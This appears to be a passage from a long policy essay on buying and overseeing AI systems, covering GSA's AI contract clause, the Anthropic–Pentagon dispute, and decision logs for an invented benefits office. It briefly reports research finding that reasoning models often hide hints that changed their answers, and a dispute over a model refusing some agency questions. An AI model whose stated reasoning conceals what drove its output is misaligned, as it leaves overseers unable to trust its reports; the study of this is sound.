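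The clause became mandatory for new GSA solicitations on 19 October. GSA also planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* listed that update for 6 November, but on 17 November Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) still described it as a plan.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compared the March and June versions, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) compared the June version with the final one.

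| Term | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases covered | All "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, except in common products such as word processors | Purchases where a language model is a "material feature" and receives or produces government data |
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Narrower | Licence to use the model |
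| Foreign components | Banned | Preference for US-run models | Preference for US-run models |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | The same principles, in detail | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | For non-compliance | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for their compliance | Duties for four defined roles | Duties for those that handle government data |

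The final text expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools, so it could apply to the benefits office's summariser and drafting system if a federal agency bought them through GSA. The clause does not apply when the model is incidental to the product or when only the contractor uses it internally, unless a contracting officer decides otherwise.

**Notices.** A contractor must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If an outside supplier retires the model, the contractor must inform the agency within five business days of the supplier's announcement. Thirty days is enough to repeat the 200-case test, which would take one caseworker two working weeks.

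If a material change makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards or degrades performance, the contractor must report it within a shorter notice period of seven calendar days. If the seven days run from the change, a caseworker with 80 drafts a day could sign 400 of them in five working days before the office heard of the problem.

Contractors must also report a security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and give daily updates until they resolve it. These incidents concern the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, so a summary that omits a doctor's letter probably wouldn't count.

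**Testing and suspension.** The government may run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses. It can suspend use at any time without first showing a fault. If it terminates an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of that order's value, and the agency would presumably have to pay the rest.

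A contractor must repeat a flow-down term in its agreements with subcontractors. One company may develop the model, another host it and a third build the product that the agency buys. The clause covers any of them that handles government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the system, and the main contractor stays responsible for the whole. Flow-down matters for notices of model changes because the main contractor may learn of a change only from its supplier.

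When the contract ends, the contractor must help the agency export its data in open or standard formats. It must then delete the data and anything it built specially for the government, including fine-tuned models, search indexes and backups, unless the contracting officer instructs otherwise in writing. Deletion protects claimants' privacy, but it could destroy material that would help explain why an old claim was refused. Legal 500 advised contractors to settle any conflict between deletion and record-keeping duties before the contract starts.

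These exit terms would lower the cost of moving to another provider. They do nothing to preserve the ability to work without one.

### Delivery and use

Legal 500 observed that the clause covers the delivery of models and "does not apply to the use of AI". The requirement closest to governing use is that the system give the government "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability", as quoted in MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. If the system works through intermediate steps, such as searching files or acting through other software, the agency must also be able to see a summary of the steps the system records.

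This could help a caseworker considerably, because a record of which documents the system retrieved might show that it never opened the medical letters. But an agency could buy a system that meets every requirement, give each caseworker 80 drafts a day and never look at the record of steps, without either party breaking the clause. The assessments the government may run have the same limit, because they test outputs.

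The exception for contractors' internal systems leaves another gap. Suppose an agency hires a firm to assess disability files, and the firm's staff use a language model to write their assessments. The agency's officials then sign decisions that depend on the model's output, although the agency never bought a model or had access to one. The clause would normally not apply, but the firm would still have to meet its contract's other requirements on the quality of the work and the handling of information.

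Contractors had asked for a broader exemption. In its comments on the March draft, CGP (2026) proposed dividing AI use into incidental, supporting and core, and applying the clause only to core use. Core use meant systems that directly produce what the contractor delivers or make decisions, while supporting use meant custom workflows that "aid but do not drive" the work. The proposal did at least classify systems by their role, which the final text largely doesn't. But a summariser that looks like supporting use when a contractor installs it can come to determine decisions once staff stop opening the files.

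### What industry objected to

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June version. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who should be responsible for a model that one company makes and another sells. Palantir, which sells a software platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for models it doesn't control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia had the opposite worry about open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to download. Such a developer may never see government data or deal with the government, so it couldn't accept duties under a federal contract.

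The objection about control is strong, because a reseller can't promise that a model will stay the same if the developer can change it without asking. But accepting the objection in full would leave the agency with a contract in which nobody has to explain a change. According to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025), the White House budget office had warned in a December 2025 memorandum on buying language models that an agency buying through a third party would depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

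GSA responded by making duties depend on who handles government data, much as Nvidia had suggested. It also exempted fully open models from the flow-down of terms on foreign control, but not models whose developers publish only the weights. A July letter from more than 230 companies, including Nvidia, had argued that open models help customers avoid dependence on a single provider. The signatories had commercial reasons to say so, but the argument is directly relevant to reliance, because an office that holds its own copy of a model can keep the version it tested after the developer has switched to a newer one.

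The final text did not resolve every objection. The clause still overrides sellers' conflicting commercial terms. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said several provisions could still deter companies from selling to the government (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of nearly all of the "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the remaining duty of accuracy and objectivity left officials some room to put political pressure on vendors.

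Most of these objections concerned contractors' obligations to the government. Companies had little reason to ask for limits on how officials use what they buy, and claimants took no part in the negotiations.

### Rules that reach the buyer's own conduct

Other federal rules govern how agencies use AI. The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the people who operate them, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

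As with New York City's hiring law, coverage depends on how heavily the organisation relies on the output. The agency judges its own reliance, so an agency that underestimates it may conclude that it has no duties.

A companion memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), directs agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor through data portability, knowledge transfer and clear pricing. It also encourages terms that require vendors to give notice before adding new AI features to a service. Together the two memoranda cover more of the problem than the GSA clause does, but they are instructions within the executive branch, and a claimant generally can't sue to enforce them.

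Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in force since 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before they put an automated decision system into use. The result places the system in one of four levels. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision, and the department must have contingency plans or a backup in case the system is unavailable. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, including systems a department builds itself.

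The Canadian backup requirement is unusually close to a rule on reliance, since it concerns whether the department could keep working without the AI system. Requiring a human to make the decision is weaker protection, because a caseworker can comply by signing drafts she has only skimmed. However, the backup could be a second computer system, which would keep payments going without preserving anyone's ability to judge a claim.

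In Europe, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission has published voluntary model contractual clauses for AI, which it updated in 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses turn much of the AI Act's list of provider duties into promises to the buyer, including documentation, logging and features for human oversight. They have become more useful since the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, because a city can use them now to require by contract what the law doesn't yet require. The promises still come mainly from the supplier, so a city that wants to limit its own caseworkers' quotas has to do so outside these clauses.

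Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that cover both AI the government buys and AI a seller uses to provide a service. They would therefore cover the firm in the earlier example, whose staff write assessments with a language model. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) advise buyers to assemble a team with varied expertise and to avoid opaque algorithms and dependence on one vendor. These are guidance, so departments don't have to follow them.

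Private buyers have no equivalent public rules, and the terms they get depend on their size. Commonly negotiated terms include confidentiality, a ban on training models with the customer's data, guaranteed availability and limits on liability. Small firms mostly accept the provider's standard terms. Palantir described GSA's June proposals as "fundamentally incompatible with customary practices in the commercial market". This suggests that few private customers get such demanding terms, though Palantir was arguing against the proposals.

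Notice of a model's retirement is easier to get. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. A company that uses such a model to screen invoices could test a replacement in that time if it had kept a set of invoices with known answers. Private buyers can also bind themselves more easily than they can bind a provider. They can, for instance, make the budget for a system conditional on a yearly check that staff can still do the work without it, though competition gives them a reason not to.

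### Systems that nobody decided to buy

Procurement rules do not check AI that an organisation acquires outside its formal purchasing process. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities about how their cities acquired AI. The cities had built their purchasing systems around competitive bidding for large contracts, but they often acquired AI in other ways, including purchases too small to require review, free trials and new features in software they already had. Employees who wanted to examine a tool sometimes learned of it only after colleagues had started using it.

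Nineteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the cities that agreed to take part may have been more interested in the problem than most. Still, the mechanism seems likely to be widespread. Review thresholds depend on price because price used to be a reasonable guide to how much a purchase mattered, but a free summariser can affect more decisions than a million-dollar payroll system.

The federal government has made it a policy to let agencies try AI very cheaply. Under its OneGov agreements, GSA arranged access to leading language models for $1 or less per agency, and 43 agencies had signed up by December 2025, Federal News Network reported. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said the prices let agencies test a technology they might not otherwise have afforded. That is a real benefit, because a trial is a better basis for a purchase than a sales presentation.

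But staff also form habits during a trial. Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of its Gemini service, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. It has extended the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027. GSA says the OneGov programme has saved $1.4 billion on AI tools for about 3.5 million employees, or $400 each. If GSA measured the saving against ordinary prices, agencies might face a bill of roughly that size when the discounts end. An agency that had measured its work before the trial would know whether the tool was worth $400 per employee, but without that measurement it might renew because its staff had come to depend on it.

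Updates are harder to catch because they may involve no new agreement. A document system that the benefits office has used for ten years might gain a "summarise" button. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) reported that GSA's June version of the clause exempted language models in common commercial products such as word processors. The final version can cover them, but it applies to new solicitations, and contracting officers can choose whether to add it to existing contracts. An office could catch more of these updates by requiring in every software contract that new AI features stay switched off until the office approves them. It would then need someone with the time to consider each request.

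### Whether buyers can regulate by contract

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells criticised the UK's reliance on public buyers to put broad principles for AI into practice, and called the idea that they can regulate this way a "regulatory hallucination". In his view, buyers lack the technical skill to write and check the requirements, so they borrow standards from the industry they are supposed to control. They also have a conflict of interest, because the body that would enforce the safeguards also wants the system running. He argued for an independent authority to oversee the public sector's use of AI.

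Other scholars see purchasing as the best lever available. Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, argued that governments can use contract terms to secure the information and oversight they need from AI vendors. Rubenstein (2021), in *Acquiring Ethical AI*, similarly argued that the federal government should use its buying power and existing acquisition rules to shape AI before agencies adopt it. A government can change its contracts without waiting for a legislature and can tailor them to a particular use. It also has the most influence over a vendor just before it signs.

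The disagreement is partly about whether each buyer needs its own expertise. GSA's clause is evidence that they don't, because a central agency wrote terms that no single office could have negotiated and kept the most important ones through two rounds of industry comment. But somebody in each agency still has to read the change notices, run the tests and decide whether a degraded model is good enough. A city of 50,000 people may have no one who can do that. Groups of local governments have begun to share standard vendor questions and template contract terms, which reduces the work of drafting a contract more than the work of enforcing it.

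Sanchez-Graells's point about conflicts of interest is harder to answer, at least on reliance. Contract terms work reasonably well for what the provider controls, such as model changes, exports and access to records. But the buyer controls the quota, the reviewer's time and the decision to let old skills lapse, and a contract with the provider won't restrain the buyer unless the provider wants to enforce it. Restraining the buyer therefore requires someone outside the transaction, though not necessarily a new authority. A legislature, a court or an existing auditor might be enough.

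### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In one prominent dispute, the seller wanted limits on use. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic and three other AI companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The department later sought to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

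The talks failed, and on 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. Such a designation allows the department to exclude a company's products from its contractors' work as well as its own. Three days after the designation, GSA circulated its March draft, which included a licence for "any lawful Government purpose". FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback* noted that this closely resembled the wording at issue in the dispute. GSA dropped the licence in June.

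Both sides raised concerns about relying on AI. Anthropic said that today's models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. The department feared that a model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and that people could die as a result. A commander who depends on a system has good reason to worry if its maker can object to the mission.

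The courts have split. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found the designation under one statute to be "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found the department's fears reasonable partly because Claude would not answer some questions from researchers at one agency, and partly because Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms. The majority held that the statute did not require malicious intent, though the dissenting judge thought it did.

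Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court gave weight to Anthropic's theoretical ability to change the model through updates. It warns that similar reasoning might apply to a cloud company that threatened to cut off a customer who didn't pay. Almost every provider of a hosted model can change it. If that ability alone were a security risk, buyers would need notice of changes, testing and a fallback for every hosted model, and excluding one company would remove very little of the risk.

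Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and seventeen former national security officials supported the request in October. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported their argument that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, since any safeguard the department disliked could lead to a designation. The department had not softened its position by 20 November. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, so weapons makers couldn't use its products for their work, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic has described its conditions more narrowly, as the two exceptions it requested.

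The case is a poor guide to what a city or a bank could achieve, because the government could close much of its supply chain to the seller, while an ordinary buyer who dislikes a seller's terms can only go elsewhere. The case also shows that a buyer with the authority to order an exit may not be able to complete it. The government continued to use a version of Claude after the designation. The appeals court regarded that work as limited, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer called the court's account "seemingly counterfactual".

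By 1 May, nine weeks after the president's order, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other companies on its classified systems, Harris and Cho reported. A customer with an enormous budget could therefore find alternatives fairly quickly, though the agreements don't show that the replacements do the same work equally well.

Contractors whose contracts include the relevant supply chain terms may also have to find and report every use of Anthropic's products in their government work, and stop using them there if the department tells them to. A company that started using AI through free trials and software updates may not have a list of those uses.

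## Decision logs and what they can prove

A list of AI systems would show such a company where its decisions might depend on a model, but not what happened in any one decision. A decision log records what the system produced, what the person saw and what she decided in each case.

Organisations keep several other records that people can mistake for a decision log. One is the technical event log, in which software records details of its own operation, such as the time of a request or an error. It might show that the drafting system produced a letter at 10:02, but not whether anyone read it.

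A public register lists systems or types of decision. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, from the Australian information regulator (OAIC), recommends that agencies publish a list of the decisions for which they use automation. A claimant could learn from such a list that the benefits office uses a drafting system, but she would learn nothing about her own file.

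A statement of reasons explains a decision to the person it affects. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies, advises that the statement can leave out complex calculations and that staff may edit it for clarity. Staff should not be able to alter the audit trail behind it. Under the guide, this trail should follow from the system's written rules, which suits a program that applies a formula. A language model has no such list of rules, so its log has to record its inputs and outputs.

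A model can also write an account of its own reasoning. A log can store that text as part of the output, but the text is only evidence of what the model wrote.

### Reviewing the process and not only the model

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposed that organisations keep records that let others review the whole process behind a decision. The paper called this "reviewability" and based it on English administrative law. An English court reviewing an official's decision mostly asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was right. The official has to consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and may take advice but can't leave the decision entirely to someone else.

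A judge can apply these rules without knowing how a model works. If the summariser omits the doctor's letter on page 41 and the caseworker never opens the file, she has decided without relevant information, whatever caused the omission. The judge needs a record of what the caseworker saw, and an explanation of the model's internal calculations would add little to it.

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and suggest records for each. For the benefits office, these would include its reasons for buying the drafting system, the results of its 200-case test, what happened in each claim, and the findings of any later audit. A decision log mostly covers the decision-making stage. If the log shows that the system often misses medical letters, an investigator would need the commissioning records to find out whether the office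 knew this when it bought the system.

They insist on recording "what actually occurs" at the decision-making stage, because daily practice often differs from the official procedure. The office's manual may require caseworkers to open every file, but that isn't evidence that they do.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend keeping records that are accurate, proportionate, and relevant and comprehensible to the people likely to review them, rather than recording everything. Too much information can hide a problem, as can too little. A claimant's lawyer who receives 40,000 pages of server messages may learn nothing from them. The paper offers a framework and leaves each organisation to choose its own records, so it doesn't show how well reviewability works in practice.

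### One refusal in two logs

In the invented benefits office, a useful entry for one claim might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and reviewer | Claim 20417, disability allowance; caseworker J. Moss, 14 April |
| System version | Drafting system 4.2, with version 11 of the office's instructions |
| Input | The 60-page file as it stood at 9:58 |
| Evidence retrieved | Pages 1–12 (claim form), 18–29 (interview notes) and 44–46 (hospital letter) |
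| Evidence left out | The other 33 pages, including page 41 (family doctor's letter) |
| Reviewer's view before seeing the output | "Probably grant. Says she can't stand for long." Saved at 10:02, before the draft appeared |
| Output | Draft refusal: "no medical evidence of limited standing"; full text saved |
| What the reviewer opened | Claim form, 3 min 10 s; draft, 2 min 20 s; nothing else |
| Decision | Refused at 10:05 |
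| Reason for agreeing or overriding | "Agree with draft. No medical evidence." Typed by the caseworker |
| Later correction | 9 November: tribunal allows the appeal, citing page 41 |

The office makes the correction as a new entry linked to the old one, and leaves the original as it was.

A poor log of the same case would read: "Claim 20417. Refusal approved. J. Moss, 14 April, 10:05."

An investigator could establish from the full entry that the system never retrieved the doctor's letter and that Moss never opened it. She could also see that Moss leaned towards granting the claim but refused it three minutes later, after reading the draft. She could then search for other refusals in which version 4.2 had left out a medical letter, which might matter more than this one case.

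She couldn't be sure that the draft changed Moss's mind. It seems likely, but Moss might have had second thoughts about the claim form. The entry doesn't show why the system passed over page 41. It records that the claim form was open, but not whether Moss read it.

The poor log records only a name, an outcome and a time, so the investigator can't tell from it that an AI system was involved. If she reads the file herself, she will find the letter on page 41 and probably conclude that Moss overlooked it. Cobbe and colleagues warn that incomplete records can mislead people about where a problem lies. The missing fields would leave Moss with all the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

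Some fields take up staff time. If Moss needs two minutes to write down a first view and has 80 claims a day, she would spend 160 of her 480 working minutes on that field. The office could ask for it in a random tenth of cases, which would take 16 minutes a day.

Recording what the system left out is easy for a 60-page file but impractical for a search across 100,000 documents. For a search that large, the office could instead save the query, the version of the collection and the documents that narrowly missed selection, so that an investigator could run the search again.

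### Showing that nobody changed the log

An office that loses an appeal might be tempted to edit its log afterwards to make it look better. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out that ordinary software logs easily record an agent's steps, but a regulator may later ask for proof that nobody has modified the logs.

A hash chain can provide some of that proof. A hash function, H, turns a text of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The software calculates the fingerprint of entry number i from the entry itself, e(i), and the previous fingerprint:

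h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

A simplified version shows the effect. Each entry is a number, and the starting fingerprint is zero. Each new fingerprint is the last three digits of the number obtained by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 31 and adding the entry.

| Entry | Fingerprint | Entry after tampering | Fingerprint after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 | 207 | 207 | 207 |
| 415 | 832 | 416 | 833 |
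| 112 | 904 | 112 | 935 |

The last entry is the same in both versions, but its fingerprint has changed, and every later fingerprint would change too. Anyone who recalculates the chain and compares it with the stored fingerprints will find the mismatch.

The toy function is easy to defeat, since replacing 415 with 1,415 leaves the fingerprint unchanged. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute entry with the same fingerprint.

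Someone who controls the entire log can still alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. The office could guard against this by sending its latest fingerprint to an outside auditor each evening. If a manager rewrote Moss's entry in November, the recalculated chain would not match the fingerprints the auditor received in April. The auditor would not notice a change made on the afternoon of 14 April, before the office sent that day's fingerprint.

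A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when somebody made it. If Moss opens page 41 and leaves to make coffee, the log will record several minutes of reading, and the chain will preserve that false entry. The chain also can't reveal a decision that nobody logged. An investigator has to compare the log with other records to find such problems, for instance by checking the number of entries against the number of letters the office posted.

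### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, these logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor how the system operates. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

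Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. An office that uses AI to draft benefit decisions could therefore comply with Article 12 and have no record of whether Moss opened the file or who reviewed the draft.

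Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this period. The provider's duty is in Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the deployer's is in paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26*.

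If the benefits office runs the drafting system on its own servers, it will probably control the logs. If the provider hosts the system, the provider may control them, and the office will need a contractual right to see them. In both cases, the record of what Moss opened may be in the office's separate case-management software. Somebody then has to join the two records, a job the Act doesn't expressly assign to anyone.

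The Act requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. A claimant would then at least know there may be logs to ask for.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, goes further than the text of the Act. It argues that companies often treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. Better evidence would include a named reviewer, her authority to decide, the events that should make her intervene, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally.

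Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standards are meant to give companies that follow them a presumption of conformity with the Act.

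CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are forecast to publish *prEN 18229-1* on 30 May 2027 and *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, the European version of the international standard, on 14 June 2027, according to the standards' catalogue entries. If these dates hold, companies will have about six months to adopt the standards before the postponed duties for uses such as benefits begin.

The standards will probably do more to improve what decision logs record about the AI system than what they record about the human reviewer. ISO/IEC 24970 covers "logging of events in AI systems", according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, and prEN 18229-1 is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. Neither description mentions recording what a reviewer read.

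### When AI material is a public record

Records laws also determine what public bodies must keep and when they may destroy it. In the United States, the National Archives issued a memo on AI dated 21 August 2026, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026).

Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether an AI prompt or output is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it, including whether officials rely on it in making a decision, share it with colleagues or save it in an agency system. Using an AI system doesn't in itself create a record, so an unused answer to a research question probably isn't one, while a draft refusal that a caseworker adopts probably is.

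But an agency may not have to keep that draft for long. The memo describes "intermediary" records, which officials use to create a later record and may destroy once the later one exists. An agency could argue that the AI draft is one of these once the refusal letter is finished. If the agency then destroyed the draft, nobody could compare it with the letter to see how much the caseworker had changed.

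The memo also gives agencies a reason to keep the draft, because it requires their records policies to protect the rights of people affected by government actions. A claimant may need the draft to show that nobody considered her evidence. Each agency decides for itself whether to keep drafts, so two agencies with the same drafting system could keep very different records.

An audit trail of prompts and results isn't necessarily a record if the agency merely leaves it inside the AI system. It becomes one if, for example, the agency captures it to investigate an employee. A claimant who wants the same audit trail depends on someone having already saved it for official use.

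The US Army has a stricter policy. According to ExecutiveGov, it required system owners in an August 2025 memo to identify, keep and secure all user interactions with AI tools, including prompts and generated content, as official records. This avoids arguments about which drafts mattered, but it means storing a lot of trivial material.

### Why approval is not a reason

Even a complete log may contain no reasoning. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman illustrates this problem in American government contracting by imagining an official in an understaffed office choosing between bidders. An AI assistant rates the proposals, writes the evaluation and recommends a winner. The official reads its fifty-page report, finds no obvious errors and adopts it. A losing bidder then challenges the award in court.

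The court will ask for more than proof that the official approved the report. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Federal purchasing rules also require the official to use her independent judgement and document her reasons for any trade-offs.

Suppose one bid costs $10 million and scores 90 points for quality, while another costs $8 million and scores 84. A log might record both scores, the recommendation to take the more expensive bid, and the official's approval at 3:15 pm. None of this explains why six points are worth $2 million. A reason would be that the more expensive bidder has already moved two similar agencies onto its software, and a failed move would cost more than the $2 million difference.

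Tillipman describes a "documentation paradox" in which AI tools produce the narratives, tables and ratings that procurement law seems to require, so the record gets longer but contains less human judgement.

Courts accept that officials rely on reports by other people. Tillipman cites a 2019 ruling that the deciding official need not repeat the evaluation team's extensive analysis. She argues that relying on a proprietary AI system is different because an official can question a human evaluator, ask him to clarify a rating and send him back to reconsider it. With a proprietary system, the official may have neither the contractual right nor the technical skill to find out how it weighed the bids.

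This distinction is convincing for a tool that produces only a score. It is less convincing for one that cites a passage in the bid for each conclusion, because the official can check the passages and disagree. Tillipman accepts such tools, provided that evaluators can also question and reject the substance of the output, not just edit its wording.

A decision log could include a field for the official's own reason, but she could paste in a sentence that the AI system wrote. The field should therefore record whether she typed the text, edited it or accepted it unchanged, although software can't detect whether she believed it.

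### The humanities grants case

A federal court in New York had to reconstruct a set of AI-assisted decisions. In April 2025, the US government terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholars and cultural organisations. McMahon (2026) ruled for the grantees in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

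Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, had given ChatGPT cursory descriptions of the grants and asked it whether each project related to diversity, equity and inclusion, with a short explanation. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the court, the government described ChatGPT as an "intermediary step". The judge rejected this because DOGE staff had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She also found no meaningful review of whether the explanations made sense.

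According to Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process*, a law firm's summary, the judge found that DOGE staff overrode recommendations from the NEH's leadership and that they, not the software, effectively controlled the terminations. Her ruling rested on free speech, equal protection and the lack of legal authority, so it doesn't settle when adopting an AI output breaches the duty to give reasons.

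The grantees had a good deal of evidence. Exhibits published by ACLS, one of the organisations that sued, include a spreadsheet of grants "to cancel" and "to keep", a text message and termination notices. But the evidence that nobody had looked at the applications was the DOGE staff's own admission, as CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reported. A log of which documents the staff had opened could have shown this even if they had denied it.

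### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Asking the model for a reason can't replace one the official didn't write down, because a model's justification may not match its decision. Roy and colleagues found this mismatch with CVs.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answer to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But a log of plausible reasoning could still leave out what determined the result.

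The fields for system version and input allow a more direct test. An investigator could run claim 20417 again with the doctor's letter added to the model's input. If the draft changes from refusal to approval, the missing letter probably explains the first result. She would have to run the claim several times both with and without the letter, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The test is impossible if the provider has retired version 4.2.

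### Staff, claimants and old entries

Managers could also use a log of how long staff spend on each page to monitor them, for example by ranking caseworkers by speed. The National Archives memo gives the investigation of an employee as an example of how an audit trail becomes a record. If Moss knows that her manager checks her reading times, she may leave files open while she does something else, which would make the log less accurate.

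Limits on access can reduce both problems. The office could agree with the caseworkers' union that supervisors see only team-level figures, and that individual entries stay closed unless there is an appeal or complaint. The entries could also protect staff. Moss's entry shows that she decided the claim in about seven minutes, which would help her argue that her quota caused the mistake.

The log also holds sensitive information about claimants. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm vulnerable people if they leak, and that law enforcement agencies may want them. The office can store page numbers and fingerprints instead of second copies of medical letters. The Ombudsman's checklist includes checking whether the audit trail shows who has viewed sensitive material. If the office puts only fingerprints in the hash chain and stores personal details separately, it can delete those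 details later without breaking the chain.

Protecting privacy can mean deleting log entries early, but people may need those entries long after a decision. Moss refused the claim on 14 April, so an office that kept logs for only six months could delete the entry on 14 October, 26 days before the tribunal allowed the appeal. In the NEH case, ASALH's *ACLS, AHA, and MLA File Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reported that documents about the ChatGPT process were released in March 2026, eleven months after the terminations, even though the grantees had sued within weeks. People who don't know that a system affected a decision about them may take years to complain.

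The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose, which gives a benefits office good grounds for keeping entries until the appeal deadline. After that, it could delete names and medical details but keep the system version, the types of document left out, the reading times and the outcomes. These would still show a pattern across thousands of claims, though a claimant with a rare illness might be identifiable even without her name.

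Nobody will ever read most log entries. Ten caseworkers who each decide 80 claims a day for 250 days produce 200,000 entries a year. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight people working full-time for a year. Reading a random sample of 200 would take 17 hours, and searching for refusals in which the system left out a medical letter would take much less time.

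A log entry that nobody has read can still be useful when someone appeals. But the office decides which entries to sample and whether to act on what it finds, and officials kept the Robodebt scheme going after their own lawyers had warned them. A claimant or inspector who doesn't trust the office to check its own log needs a right to see it.

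## Audit rights and who can use them

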